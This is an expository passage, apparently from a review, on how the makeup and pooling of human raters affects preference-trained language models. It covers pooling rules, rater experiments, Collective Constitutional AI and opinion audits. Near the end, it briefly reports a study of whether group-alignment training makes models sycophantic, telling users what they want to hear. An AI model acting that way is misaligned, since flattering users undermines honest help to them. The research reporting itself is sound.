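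Accuracy for a group depends on how many raters come from it, so serving a small group this way requires a lot of recruiting. A developer who recruits at random needs about 20,000 people to get 1,000 raters from a group that makes up 5 percent of the population. The gain also depends on how similar the members' preferences are. Brodkey and colleagues prove that distortion approaches 1, the ideal, when nearly all members share a favourite answer that the penalty allows. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than with a single model. Demographic groups are often closer to this second case, because their members disagree so much. Even in this example, a fifth of the majority's choices favour the blunt answer, which the majority's model would almost never give.

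Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems can divide people unnecessarily and may conflict with each other. A national government might also want one system for everybody.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose **maximising the reward of the worst-off group**. The developer trains a reward model for each group, then repeatedly finds the group that the current model serves worst and trains toward that group's reward. The developer doesn't need demographic labels, because the method groups raters by their choices. The developer assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their judgments, retrains each reward model on its newly assigned raters, and repeats. In the test with simulated raters, this put everyone in the right group after four rounds.

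In the example, the community does much better, but the majority's match falls from 80 to 50 percent. A group of 1 percent would have the same influence as a group of 20 percent. The result also depends on where the developer sets zero for each group's rewards, which the data can't settle because comparisons show only the gap between two rewards. The 50 percent in the table comes from placing zero midway between the rewards for the two answers. If zero is instead the reward for each group's less preferred answer, the model gives the warm answer 68 percent of the time.

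In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, the majority lost little or nothing. But in one of them, the same review could satisfy both groups, because the majority wanted cheerful film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. It is harder to satisfy both groups when one wants soothing answers and the other wants answers without soothing talk.

**Keeping the distribution** means training the model to give each answer as often as raters picked it. Setting β to 1 does this only if the model gives each answer equally often before training. A model that starts out giving the blunt answer 90 percent of the time would give the warm one only 17 percent of the time after training, even though raters picked it 65 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore replace the penalty with a term that rewards variety, which removes the starting model's influence. In tests on two small language models,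 this brought the models' answers 29 and 41 percent closer to the distribution implied by the reward model than standard RLHF did.

The drawback of keeping the distribution is that people get answers at random. A member of the community has a 65 percent chance of getting the warm answer, and someone who wants comfort has a 35 percent chance of getting the blunt one. The 35 percent also doesn't represent the community, because the majority made nearly half of the blunt choices. On factual questions, a model that kept the distribution would repeat the raters' mistakes as often as they made them.

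The choice between these remedies is partly moral. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that weighting by population, weighting groups equally and protecting the worst-off group reflect different priorities.

### Proposals from social choice theory

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Conitzer and colleagues propose several ways to make this combining explicit in training. A jury could rank answers to the same prompt, and the developer would combine the rankings by a rule it chose openly. Or a model could learn to predict each kind of rater's scores, and the developer would combine the predictions for a simulated panel that mirrors the public. The system could also present several winning answers together. The nervous speaker might then get both the warm answer and the blunt one, though the reply would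 be longer.

Many such methods need to know who gave each judgment. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that developers often lack this information, and that without it they may be unable to find even the single model with the highest average reward. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) partly avoids this problem by using the comparisons alone to work out which group sizes are possible. For example, if 35 percent of judgments favour the blunt answer and raters are always consistent, the people who prefer it can't make up more than 35 percent of the pool. The method then has the model answer in proportion to the estimated group sizes, with a setting that shifts it back toward the majority's choice.

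A developer could also train a few reward models that together represent the whole pool. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) finds that these models can't represent the pool proportionally in general, but can if preferences have a simple structure. One such structure is a single scale, such as blunt to warm, on which each person likes an answer less the further it is from their favourite point.

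Peters (2024), in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that when a jury decides each prompt separately, the same majority can win every time. If 60 percent of raters dislike emojis and 40 percent enjoy them, every combined ranking disfavours emojis. Peters suggests tracking each rater across prompts and giving more weight to those who have often lost. One such rule, which dates from 1894, ensures that a united 30 percent of voters get a decision they approve of at least 30 percent of the time. In the emoji example, about 40 percent of the rankings would then favour emojis.

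Peters warns that this proportionality might be lost when the developer fits the reward model or trains the language model, and the equations show how. If the side that won a prompt can't be predicted from the prompt itself, the reward model learns a 60 to 40 preference against emojis. With a β of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the language model would then use emojis in fewer than 2 percent of its answers. To preserve the minority's 40 percent, the developer would also have to change the training objective, for example to the one Xiao and colleagues propose.

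## Training experiments: changing the raters and measuring the model

The pooling equations describe ideal training, often on unlimited data. To learn how much the raters matter when judgments are limited and inconsistent, researchers can train copies of one model on different people's judgments and compare the results. Few have done this with real people's judgments.

### One group at a time

Ali and colleagues made the most direct comparison of groups. Between September 2024 and January 2025, they recruited their 1,095 US and German raters through Prolific and asked each to rate five chatbot answers. The raters used a five-point scale to say how much they agreed that an answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotyped or helpful. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three people rating each answer.

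Every prompt was about gender, including one about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The answers came from a small open model without safety filtering. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality, so the answers varied in outlook. Everyone rated answers from the same set, so differences between groups can't come from the topics people chose, as they could in the PRISM dataset.

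Men were less likely than women to rate an answer as toxic or stereotyped. Black participants were more likely than white participants to call an answer emotionally aware or sensitive, and conservatives were more likely to do so than liberals. Of the 70 demographic differences tested in the regressions, seven were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce three or four. All seven had p-values of 0.01 or less, so most are probably real.

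Ali and colleagues report these gaps as percentages, such as men rating answers "18% less toxic", but they are changes in odds. If 40 percent of women agreed that an answer was toxic, odds 18 percent lower would mean about 35 percent of men agreed. In the abstract, Ali and colleagues also write that conservatives rated answers 27.9 percent higher than liberals on emotional awareness, but in the body of the paper they give that number for sensitivity and 27 percent for emotional awareness. The mismatch is too small to change any conclusion.

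The researchers then used DPO to train a separate model on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings for each group being compared. The 138 Black participants could supply at most 690 ratings of each quality, so the comparison by ethnicity used little data. To check that the results didn't depend on one model, they repeated the training with seven open models, all "uncensored" versions with 1 to 14 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave each new answer a toxicity score from 0 to 1 and a yes or no for emotional awareness.

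| Groups compared | Quality | How the groups rated answers | How the trained models differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | Men's odds of a higher rating were 18% lower | The women's model scored 0.035 lower |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | Conservatives' odds of a higher rating were 27% higher | The liberals' model scored 0.049 higher |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | Black participants' odds of a higher rating were 44% higher | The white participants' model scored 0.046 higher |

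A gap of 0.049 means GPT-4o-mini judged about one more answer in 20 to be emotionally aware. All three gaps were statistically significant when the researchers combined the results from the seven models. These gaps are the best evidence so far that real groups' ratings can produce measurably different models.

Repeating the training on seven models makes a technical fluke less likely, but it doesn't add any raters. If the 138 Black participants happened to include a few people with unusual tastes, all seven models could have learned from them. Training models on two random halves of the whole pool would have shown how much chance differences between raters make models differ, but Ali and colleagues did not include that control.

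It would have been useful, because people in the same group often disagreed. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both women and men. Another sample of women might therefore have produced a somewhat different "women's model".

### Whether the models took on each group's view

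Women found more of the answers toxic than men did, and the model trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers. Black and conservative participants saw more emotional awareness in the answers, but GPT-4o-mini scored the models trained on their ratings as less emotionally aware.

Part of the explanation is that DPO uses only the order of two ratings, so a group's tendency to rate generously can't affect the model. The differences between the models must come from which answers each group rated higher, or from how often its ratings produced a clear order, but Ali and colleagues don't report either.

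The experiment can't distinguish between two possible explanations for the lower score. Black participants may have recognised emotional awareness in answers that GPT-4o-mini, the judge, rates as cold. In that case, the lower score would be a sign that training had worked, because the model had learned their view and the judge's ratings didn't match it. Alternatively, generous raters may have given high marks to so many answers that few clear differences remained to learn from. The lower score would then mean only that the model had learned less.

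The rating method also adds noise. Each participant rated five answers drawn at random from 1,761, so hardly anyone can have rated two answers to the same prompt. The two ratings in a training pair must usually have come from different people, so one answer could get the higher rating because it was better or because a more lenient person rated it.

Ali and colleagues describe higher emotional awareness as an improvement, but they rely on GPT-4o-mini to judge it. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with it 85 percent of the time. This suggests that it judges obvious cases well, but not whether it is equally fair to each group's idea of emotional awareness. If GPT-4o-mini matches white raters best by default, as the models in Occhipinti and colleagues' tests did, it would favour models trained on white participants.

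The experiment shows that changing the raters can change the model, but not that any group got a model that served it better. Nobody asked Black participants, or any other group, whether they preferred the model trained on their own group's ratings.

### What raters have in common

The effects of a group's ratings were also narrow. Training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's made no significant difference to the models' emotional awareness, and training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness instead of conservatives' made no significant difference to toxicity. If the models had absorbed a group's wider outlook, both qualities should have been affected. A weak effect could have gone undetected, but there is no sign that training a model on a few hundred of a group's ratings of one quality also gives it the group's other values.

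Training on everyone's ratings had much broader effects. Toxicity ratings from the whole pool cut the models' toxicity by about 0.24, roughly seven times the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. They also raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as the 0.083 gained by training on emotional awareness ratings. Training on emotional awareness ratings also reduced toxicity, by about 0.15. The models seem to have learned mainly a preference most participants shared, for decent answers over nasty ones. The starting models had little or no safety training, so this preference could change them a lot.

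*BA-DPO* (2026) gives further evidence that models learn what their raters have in common. The researchers planted biases in one dataset's ratings so they would know how much bias a model could absorb. In another dataset, with real raters, they studied preferences for length and formatting. Every model they trained with DPO learned the shared bias in every setting. They could not run the same test on text that signals a writer's or subject's gender or race, because they knew of no public preference data with both such text and identifiable raters.

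A demographically varied pool can therefore still pass on to the model a habit its members share. If online workers of every ethnicity tend to favour longer answers, recruiting from more ethnic groups will not remove that tendency.

These experiments also made the largest possible change in the raters, because each of Ali and colleagues' pools contained only one of the two groups. A developer would usually be choosing between, say, 20 and 30 percent conservatives. If the effect were proportional to a group's share, that shift would change emotional awareness by about 0.005, or one answer in 200. Pooling isn't proportional, so the change could be much larger on prompts where the other raters are almost evenly split, but on most prompts it would probably be too small to notice.

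### How the developer combines ratings

In the same study, how Ali and colleagues combined the ratings made a bigger difference than which group gave them. They combined the whole pool's toxicity ratings in five ways and trained the seven models on each version.

| Treatment of disagreement | Labels available for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
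| Average the ratings of each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | Roughly 260 | −0.039 |

The gap between keeping every rating and taking the most common one is 0.084, more than twice the gap between the women's and men's models. Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives and that disagreement contains useful information.

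The amount of data can explain some of these differences. Participants disagreed on about 85 percent of answers, so the version trained only on unanimous ratings had few examples. But averaging, like majority voting, left one label per answer, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the number of labels isn't the main reason majority voting did worse.

Random tie-breaking may explain why majority voting did hardly better than keeping one person's rating. When three people choose among five possible ratings, there is often no majority. If an answer gets a 1, a 3 and a 5, the average is 3, a fair summary of a divided response. Under majority voting, the same ratings are a three-way tie, which the researchers broke at random, so the answer could just as easily get a 1 or a 5. With 25 people rating each answer, ties would be rarer and majority voting's disadvantage might shrink.

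There is therefore good evidence that crude ways of combining ratings waste information, but weaker evidence that keeping every rating preserves minority views. The researchers measured how toxic the models were, not whether they reflected minority views. DPO still fits a single model to all the conflicting ratings, so a view can be present in the training data and have almost no effect on the model's answers.

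The number of points on the scale mattered too. Training on the five-point ratings cut toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 when the researchers reduced the scale to three points and 0.198 when they reduced it to two. For the two-point version, they discarded neutral ratings, so this test also changed the amount of data. But a coarser scale does hide some preferences, such as when someone rates one answer "disagree" and another "strongly disagree" and both become "disagree".

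The last experiment changed the training method. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimization (GRPO) reduced it by only 0.020 with the same ratings. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers and learns from how each scores against the others. The same raters can therefore have about eight times as much influence under one training setup as under another. Better settings might have improved GRPO, so the result doesn't show that it is generally worse.

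All of these results come from weak models. Two of the seven scored no better than guessing on a general knowledge test. Stronger models may respond differently, especially if extensive safety training has already made them less toxic.

### A panel drawn by lottery

Sana and colleagues compared mixed pools of raters, which is closer to a real recruitment decision. Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO), draws a panel by lot (sortition) from PRISM to match the US public.

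Many lotteries could draw panels that meet the researchers' demographic quotas. An algorithm called LEXIMIN chooses the one that makes the lowest chance of being picked as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. It gives people with identical traits the same chance of being picked.

Suppose the quotas require 15 people over 65 and the pool contains only 20. Those 20 people have an average 75 percent chance of a seat, while several hundred people in their twenties might each have a 5 percent chance. The largest panel that could meet all the US quotas had 145 members.

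The researchers call the single panel they drew the "hard panel", and the whole pool weighted by each person's chance of being drawn the "soft panel":

hard panel loss = (1/k) × sum of L_i over the panel's members

soft panel loss = (1/k) × sum of π_i × L_i over all raters

L_i is the average training loss on rater i's comparisons, which measures how badly the model fits them. Because it is an average, a rater who made 100 comparisons counts no more than one who made ten. The panel size is k, and π_i is the probability that rater i is on the panel.

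The two losses are equal on average over all the panels the lottery could draw. Suppose there are three raters, Ana, Ben and Cal, and two seats. The quotas allow only Ana with Ben or Ana with Cal, and the two pairs are equally likely. Ana is certain to get a seat, and Ben and Cal each have a 0.5 chance. Ana has half the influence in every draw, while Ben and Cal average a quarter each over many draws. The soft panel gives them those shares in a single training run.

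Sana and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on data from the hard panel, the soft panel, the unweighted full pool and a fourth set of 230 people whom PRISM marks as a representative US sample. They started from the base model, which had learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant.

Their test used 75 publicly written principles from *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle. It then ranked the answers of the four trained models and the untrained one, judging each set of answers five times in different orders. The hard panel's model beat the representative US sample's model in 57.6 percent of comparisons and the full pool's model in 61.8 percent. The soft panel's model beat the full pool's model in 52.0 percent.

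### Why the panel may have won

The models differed in more than their raters, which weakens the support these results seem to give for recruiting a representative panel. To give every model the same number of training steps, Sana and colleagues reused the smaller datasets more often. Two passes over the full pool's comparisons took as many steps as about 20 passes over the hard panel's. The last column below shows how many of the four other models each model outranked on average.

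| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average passes | Rivals outranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| Representative US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

Models did better the more times they were trained on the same data, even though repetition can harm a model by making it memorise examples. One possible reason is that a base model also has to learn to behave like an assistant, and twenty passes over the same conversations may teach this more thoroughly than two. GPT-5.2 might then pick that model's answers under almost any principle.

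Sana and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They measured how far training had moved each model's parameters from their starting values and found larger changes in the two models trained on small datasets. They retrained those two for fewer steps, so that the changes were about as large as in the other models. The models' ranking stayed the same, and the hard panel's model still outranked 2.44 rivals on average.

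This rules out the possibility that the panel did better only because its model had changed more. Repetition could still have had an effect, because even the shorter run made about 12 passes over the panel's comparisons and seven over the US sample's. Two models can move equally far from their starting point even if one trained on fewer examples and repeated them more often.

A fair control would be a model trained for the same number of steps on data from 145 people drawn at random, without quotas. If it did as well as the hard panel's model, demographic balance would have contributed nothing. Sana and colleagues mention random baselines when describing how they calculated the chances of selection, but they don't report training a model on a random panel.

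They also drew only one balanced panel. Their range for its win rate over the full pool, 60.2 to 63.4 percent, accounts for variation in the test but not for how the result might differ with another draw. When they repeated the experiment with models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, the five models ranked in the same order. But they describe only one hard panel, and testing it on more models can't show whether it was typical.

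The soft panel avoids both problems because it used almost the same comparisons as the full pool, made the same number of passes and didn't depend on one draw. Its win rate of 52.0 percent is therefore the best estimate of the effect of demographic balance, though it may be too high. The soft panel gave each rater equal weight before adjusting for demographics, while the full pool gave each comparison equal weight, so raters who supplied more comparisons had more influence on the full pool's model. Some of the 2-point advantage could come from correcting that imbalance.

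The raters' locations are another reason to doubt that the panel succeeded because it represented Americans. Most of its members lived outside the US, including 27 in the UK. Yet on principles written by Americans, its model did better than the model trained on the representative US sample. Sana and colleagues suggest that their lottery may have covered rare combinations of traits better or reduced the influence of a few unusual raters, but they leave both explanations for later work.

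The test was also unlikely to detect a minority's values. Huang and colleagues had kept only the principles with broad support, so the 75 leave out most of the questions on which Americans disagree. A high score meant that a model followed widely shared wishes, such as being honest and easy to understand. If the panel had made its model more responsive to older Catholics, for example, this test could hardly have shown it.

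### Letting the public write the rules

Huang and colleagues had run an earlier experiment that changed the rules instead of the raters. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match participants by race because the survey company did not offer that option. They also excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

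Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's short statements. They contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant and offensive statements, which left 275. They then decided which of these would become rules.

A simple majority would have let the largest faction decide everything. Instead, software sorted participants into opinion groups by how they had voted, and it found two. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agreed with it:

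group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. If everyone in group A and 70 percent of group B support a statement, 90 percent of participants support it, but it scores 0.70. A statement that 86 percent of each group supports scores 0.74. The cutoff was about 0.72, so only the second statement would become a rule, even though more people support the first.

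This method can protect a minority from rules it dislikes, but it can't give the minority a rule that only its own members want. If the plain-speaking community formed one of the two groups, it could block a rule requiring the model to sound soothing, but it couldn't get one adopted that required the model to be blunt. If the software placed the community inside a larger group, its objections would have much less effect.

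Anthropic trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own published rules. Everything else was identical, including the human ratings of helpfulness. This is a cleaner comparison than either of the rater experiments, because only the rules could have caused any consistent difference. About half of the ideas in the two sets overlapped. The public's rules put more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities.

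The two models performed about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The improvement was comparatively large for disability. Raters seem to have slightly preferred the company's model for harmlessness, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

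Huang and colleagues also compared the models' answers to opinion surveys with Americans' answers. The public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to every political group, from very liberal to very conservative. The researchers think this happened because the public's rules called for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion. Participants had said how they wanted a chatbot to behave, and many apparently didn't want it to repeat their own politics. A model can therefore follow a group's wishes more closely while answering surveys less like its members do.

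The public's model sometimes gave fuller answers to questions of fact. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the evidence shows that the landing was real, while the company's model refused to answer. Both this answer and the reluctance to discuss politics fit a set of rules that emphasizes objectivity.

Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its rules. The people who compared the models were paid raters from another company, not the adults who had written the rules, so even this experiment did not test whether the public those adults represented preferred the result.

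### Later attempts to use public input

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise that did not include training models for comparison. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models. The model's rankings agreed with the people's about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

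OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to its rules. After internal review, it adopted some and rejected or postponed others. In Coyne's terms, participants supplied evidence, while the company kept the authority to decide. The company focused on preferences that participants broadly shared and left divisions among participants for future research. It did not ask participants whether the proposed changes matched what they had meant.

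Both projects handled disagreement mainly by looking for common ground. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose recording it instead. They imagine a set of rules for a Danish national model that citizens would help write and regularly revise. If people still disagreed about values after informed discussion, and the disagreement tracked membership in an identifiable group, the rules would include both the main wording and the minority's, with equal standing. The same people would draft both so that the minority's version was just as well written.

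Whether such a rule would help the minority depends on how the model uses it. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that the model could present both positions, use the minority's version in certain settings or refer the question to a person. They did not train a model on such a document, but they tested the revision process in a computer simulation. The process stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that three quarters of the deciding committee acted in good faith.

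### Experiments on a group's share

Other recent experiments each cover part of the original question. *MixDPO* (2026) reports how strongly a small Llama model, after DPO training on PRISM and on a second preference dataset, favoured the answers picked by raters with different levels of education. The model tended to favour a group's answers less strongly when that group had supplied fewer comparisons. This pattern appeared in both datasets, and the theory of pooling predicts it for a small group with distinct preferences.

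But the researchers only observed the groups' shares and did not change them. People with an uncommon level of education might also rate less consistently or ask about harder subjects. If so, a model would fit them poorly even if they made up half the pool.

*When Preferences Diverge* (2025) varied the share of simulated minority judgments used to train image-generating models. It simulated them by reversing a random portion of the preference labels, and the model got worse as that portion grew. Random reversals are a poor imitation of a real minority, and the paper acknowledges that real minority judgments would follow a different pattern. If 20 percent of people prefer muted colours, their choices all push the model toward muted colours, while random errors push it in every direction and mostly weaken what it learns from everyone else. Chakraborty and colleagues gave their minority consistent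 preferences, but used GPT-4 to simulate both groups.

Researchers can also train a model for one group without using ratings. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) studies a model with separate components, each trained on text written by people from one group, such as Germans or conservatives. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) trains models on each group's most common answers to Pew survey questions, so someone who disagrees with most of their group has no influence on its model. The researchers also test whether such training makes a model more inclined to tell users what they want to hear, even when nothing in the conversation mentions a group. Training might bring a model closer to a group's opinions and also cause this unwanted change, which a test of opinions alone would miss.

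### The experiment still missing

It is hard to find an experiment that changes real groups' shares of a mixed rater pool and then asks those groups to judge the resulting models. Such an experiment would be expensive but not especially complicated.

Researchers would first find prompts on which two groups disagree and others on which they agree, using people who would take no part in the rest of the experiment. The plain-speaking community and its neighbours might disagree about the nervous speaker and agree about requests for recipes. The researchers would also record how divided the neighbours are among themselves on each prompt, because a minority should have the most influence where the majority is split.

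The researchers would then build pools of equal size in which the community made up 0, 10, 25, 50 or 100 percent of the raters. All raters would judge the same answers under the same instructions, and every model would train for the same number of passes. The researchers would need to draw raters for each pool several times independently, to separate the effect of the community's share from that of a few unusual people.

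Finally, new members of both groups would compare the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The effects may be small, so this stage would need many people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true win rate of 52 percent, like the soft panel's, researchers would need about 4,900 independent comparisons from each group. Detecting a win rate of 55 percent would take about 780.

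If the community preferred the model trained with 25 percent of its raters from that community, mainly on prompts about tone, then recruiting those raters would have given the model some of the community's values. If both groups preferred that model equally, and as much on prompts about recipes as on prompts about nerves, the new raters would probably just have been better at judging answers.

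## Audits of finished models: whose opinions come out

Experiments that swap one group of raters for another require control over a model's training, but anyone who can use a finished model can audit it. Researchers repeatedly give the model survey questions or value-laden requests and compare its answers with those of population groups.

### Scoring a model against a group

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used US opinion polls whose answers mostly run in a natural order, such as "very important" to "not at all important". Their score for one question is

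similarity = 1 − distance ÷ (number of options − 1)

The distance is the average number of steps along the scale that the group's answers would have to move to match the model's. Researchers calculate it for each question by adding up the gaps between the two sets of cumulative percentages, then average the scores across questions.

Suppose a survey asks how important it is to comfort a nervous friend before giving advice. The table shows invented answers from the plain-speaking community, its neighbours and two models.

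| | Very | Somewhat | Not very | Not at all | Similarity to community | Similarity to neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 1 | 0.70 |
| Neighbours | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.70 | 1 |
| Warm model | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Random model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The warm model's cumulative percentages are 80, 100 and 100, and the neighbours' are 40, 70 and 90. The gaps of 40, 30 and 10 points add up to 0.8 steps, so the similarity is 1 − 0.8/3, or 0.73.

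The warm model's answers lean toward the neighbours' opinion, and its scores reflect this. But the random model, which favours no opinion, scores higher with both groups because its answers are spread out, as people's are. RLHF tends to concentrate a model's answers on the most popular option, so it can lower the model's similarity to a group even while moving its answers toward that group's main opinion. A useful audit therefore reports which way the answers lean as well as how similar they are to the group's.

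### Twenty-one models and five countries

The largest recent comparison found that models lean the same way and differ from each other much less than people do. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) worked with the polling company YouGov to survey 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and showed each person 20 of them. For each prompt, the person chose among four answers. Two reflected opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

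Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones, and the second from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. A secular or self-expressive choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival-oriented one 0.

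The researchers then had 21 leading models answer the same prompts freely, 20 times each, and used GPT-4o to score the answers. People's average scores clustered around the balanced middle, with many people on every side. In English, every model's scores fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 41 percent of people's scores were at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions.

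Two features of the study probably widen the gap. Each person's score rests on few choices, perhaps seven per dimension, so some of the variation between people is chance, while the models' scores are averaged over all the prompts. The main analysis also left out every case where someone picked the ordinary Llama answer, which probably leans the same way as the other models' answers. People may therefore be somewhat closer to the models than 41 percent suggests, although chance can't explain why all 21 models lean in one direction.

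### Choosing among similar answers

This uniformity limits what raters can express. Developers usually have a model independently generate several answers to a prompt, then ask raters to choose among them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, a religious rater can only say which secular answer is best.

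On average, 15 percent of sets of four independently drawn answers included a traditional answer, and 30 percent included a survival-oriented one. If blunt answers to the nervous speaker were as rare as traditional ones, and the plain-speaking community supplied 25 percent of the raters, those raters would have a blunt answer to choose in only about 4 percent of all judgments (25 percent of 15 percent).

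Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters for training. They took the prompts from PRISM and replaced the human raters with a GPT-4o judge that always picked the answer that better fitted one chosen value, such as traditional values. This imitates a pool in which every rater holds that value and applies it consistently. They then used four methods, including DPO, to try to steer two Llama models toward the value. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, the trained models beat the untrained ones only about half the time, no better than chance. A pool drawn entirely from one group can therefore fail to steer a model toward that group's values if the answers don't differ on what the group cares about.

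As a remedy, the researchers propose making the candidate answers differ on purpose, which they call negatively correlated sampling. They asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", instead of drawing four independently. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30 to 53 percent. Models trained on choices among these answers beat the originals about 70 to 90 percent of the time. The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so these win rates show that the models learned to match the judge's labels for each value, which may differ from the labels people would give.

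This may partly explain why Ali and colleagues could detect differences between models trained on different groups' ratings. They had told the model that wrote the answers to adopt contrasting outlooks, so raters had something to disagree about.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on each one. However, a model still determines which values count as diverse, and 40 percent of the test sets still contained no traditional answer. Better candidates also don't solve the pooling problem, because a minority may still be outvoted even when the answer it wants is available.

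### Before and after human feedback

Audits also provide evidence of how much of a model's outlook comes from raters. Early audits compared models before and after training on human feedback. Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, trained only on internet text, and the rest were trained further on people's answers or judgments.

The models' opinions differed from those of US groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Some models trained on feedback leaned left, and the models reflected people over 65 and widowed people especially poorly. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) looked beyond the US in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. They found that preference training created disparities between English dialects and between different countries' opinions, though it improved models' abilities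 in several languages.

These models are now several generations old. The comparisons also don't separate the stages of training that follow the base model. Developers usually train the model to imitate sample answers (supervised fine-tuning) before training it on raters' choices, so a shift between the base model and the finished one could come from either stage.

### The stage at which opinions form

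Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (*Value Drifts*, 2025) separated the stages by testing models repeatedly during training. They used four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

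Sample answers changed the models' positions quickly. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its neutral share on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the training. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, its neutral share hardly rose, but its supportive share rose by 15 points. Neither dataset's compilers had set out to teach opinions, but in each case the model picked up the position most common in its training examples. About 72 percent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

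The next stage, preference training, had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues describe the change as minimal, but their figures vary a good deal. The table shows by how many percentage points the average probability of a supportive answer rose after training on the UltraFeedback dataset. PPO is the usual reinforcement learning method in RLHF, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its original version.

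| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Immigration | 11 | 2 | 18 |
| Climate change | 20 | 1 | 27 |

A rise of 27 points is larger than the one Alpaca produced on immigration, so "minimal" understates some of these results. The UltraFeedback results are also poor evidence about human raters, because an AI model supplied that dataset's judgments. When the researchers trained on Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker data, the models' positions on abortion stayed stable.

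Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take similar positions and differ mostly in length, tone and style. To test this, the researchers had a model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then always marked the same side as preferred. On immigration, DPO now raised the small Llama model's support by 53 points when support was the preferred side, and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO hardly moved it in either direction, probably because of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When they weakened the penalty, the model moved further.

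Raters' opinions on immigration may have little effect because the answers they see rarely differ on the subject. The answers do vary in tone, so the plain-speaking community might have more influence on how a chatbot comforts people than on which policies it favours. People who write sample answers may also have more influence on a model's opinions than people who choose between answers. InstructGPT's contractors did both jobs, but in WildChat and Alpaca the answers came from other models.

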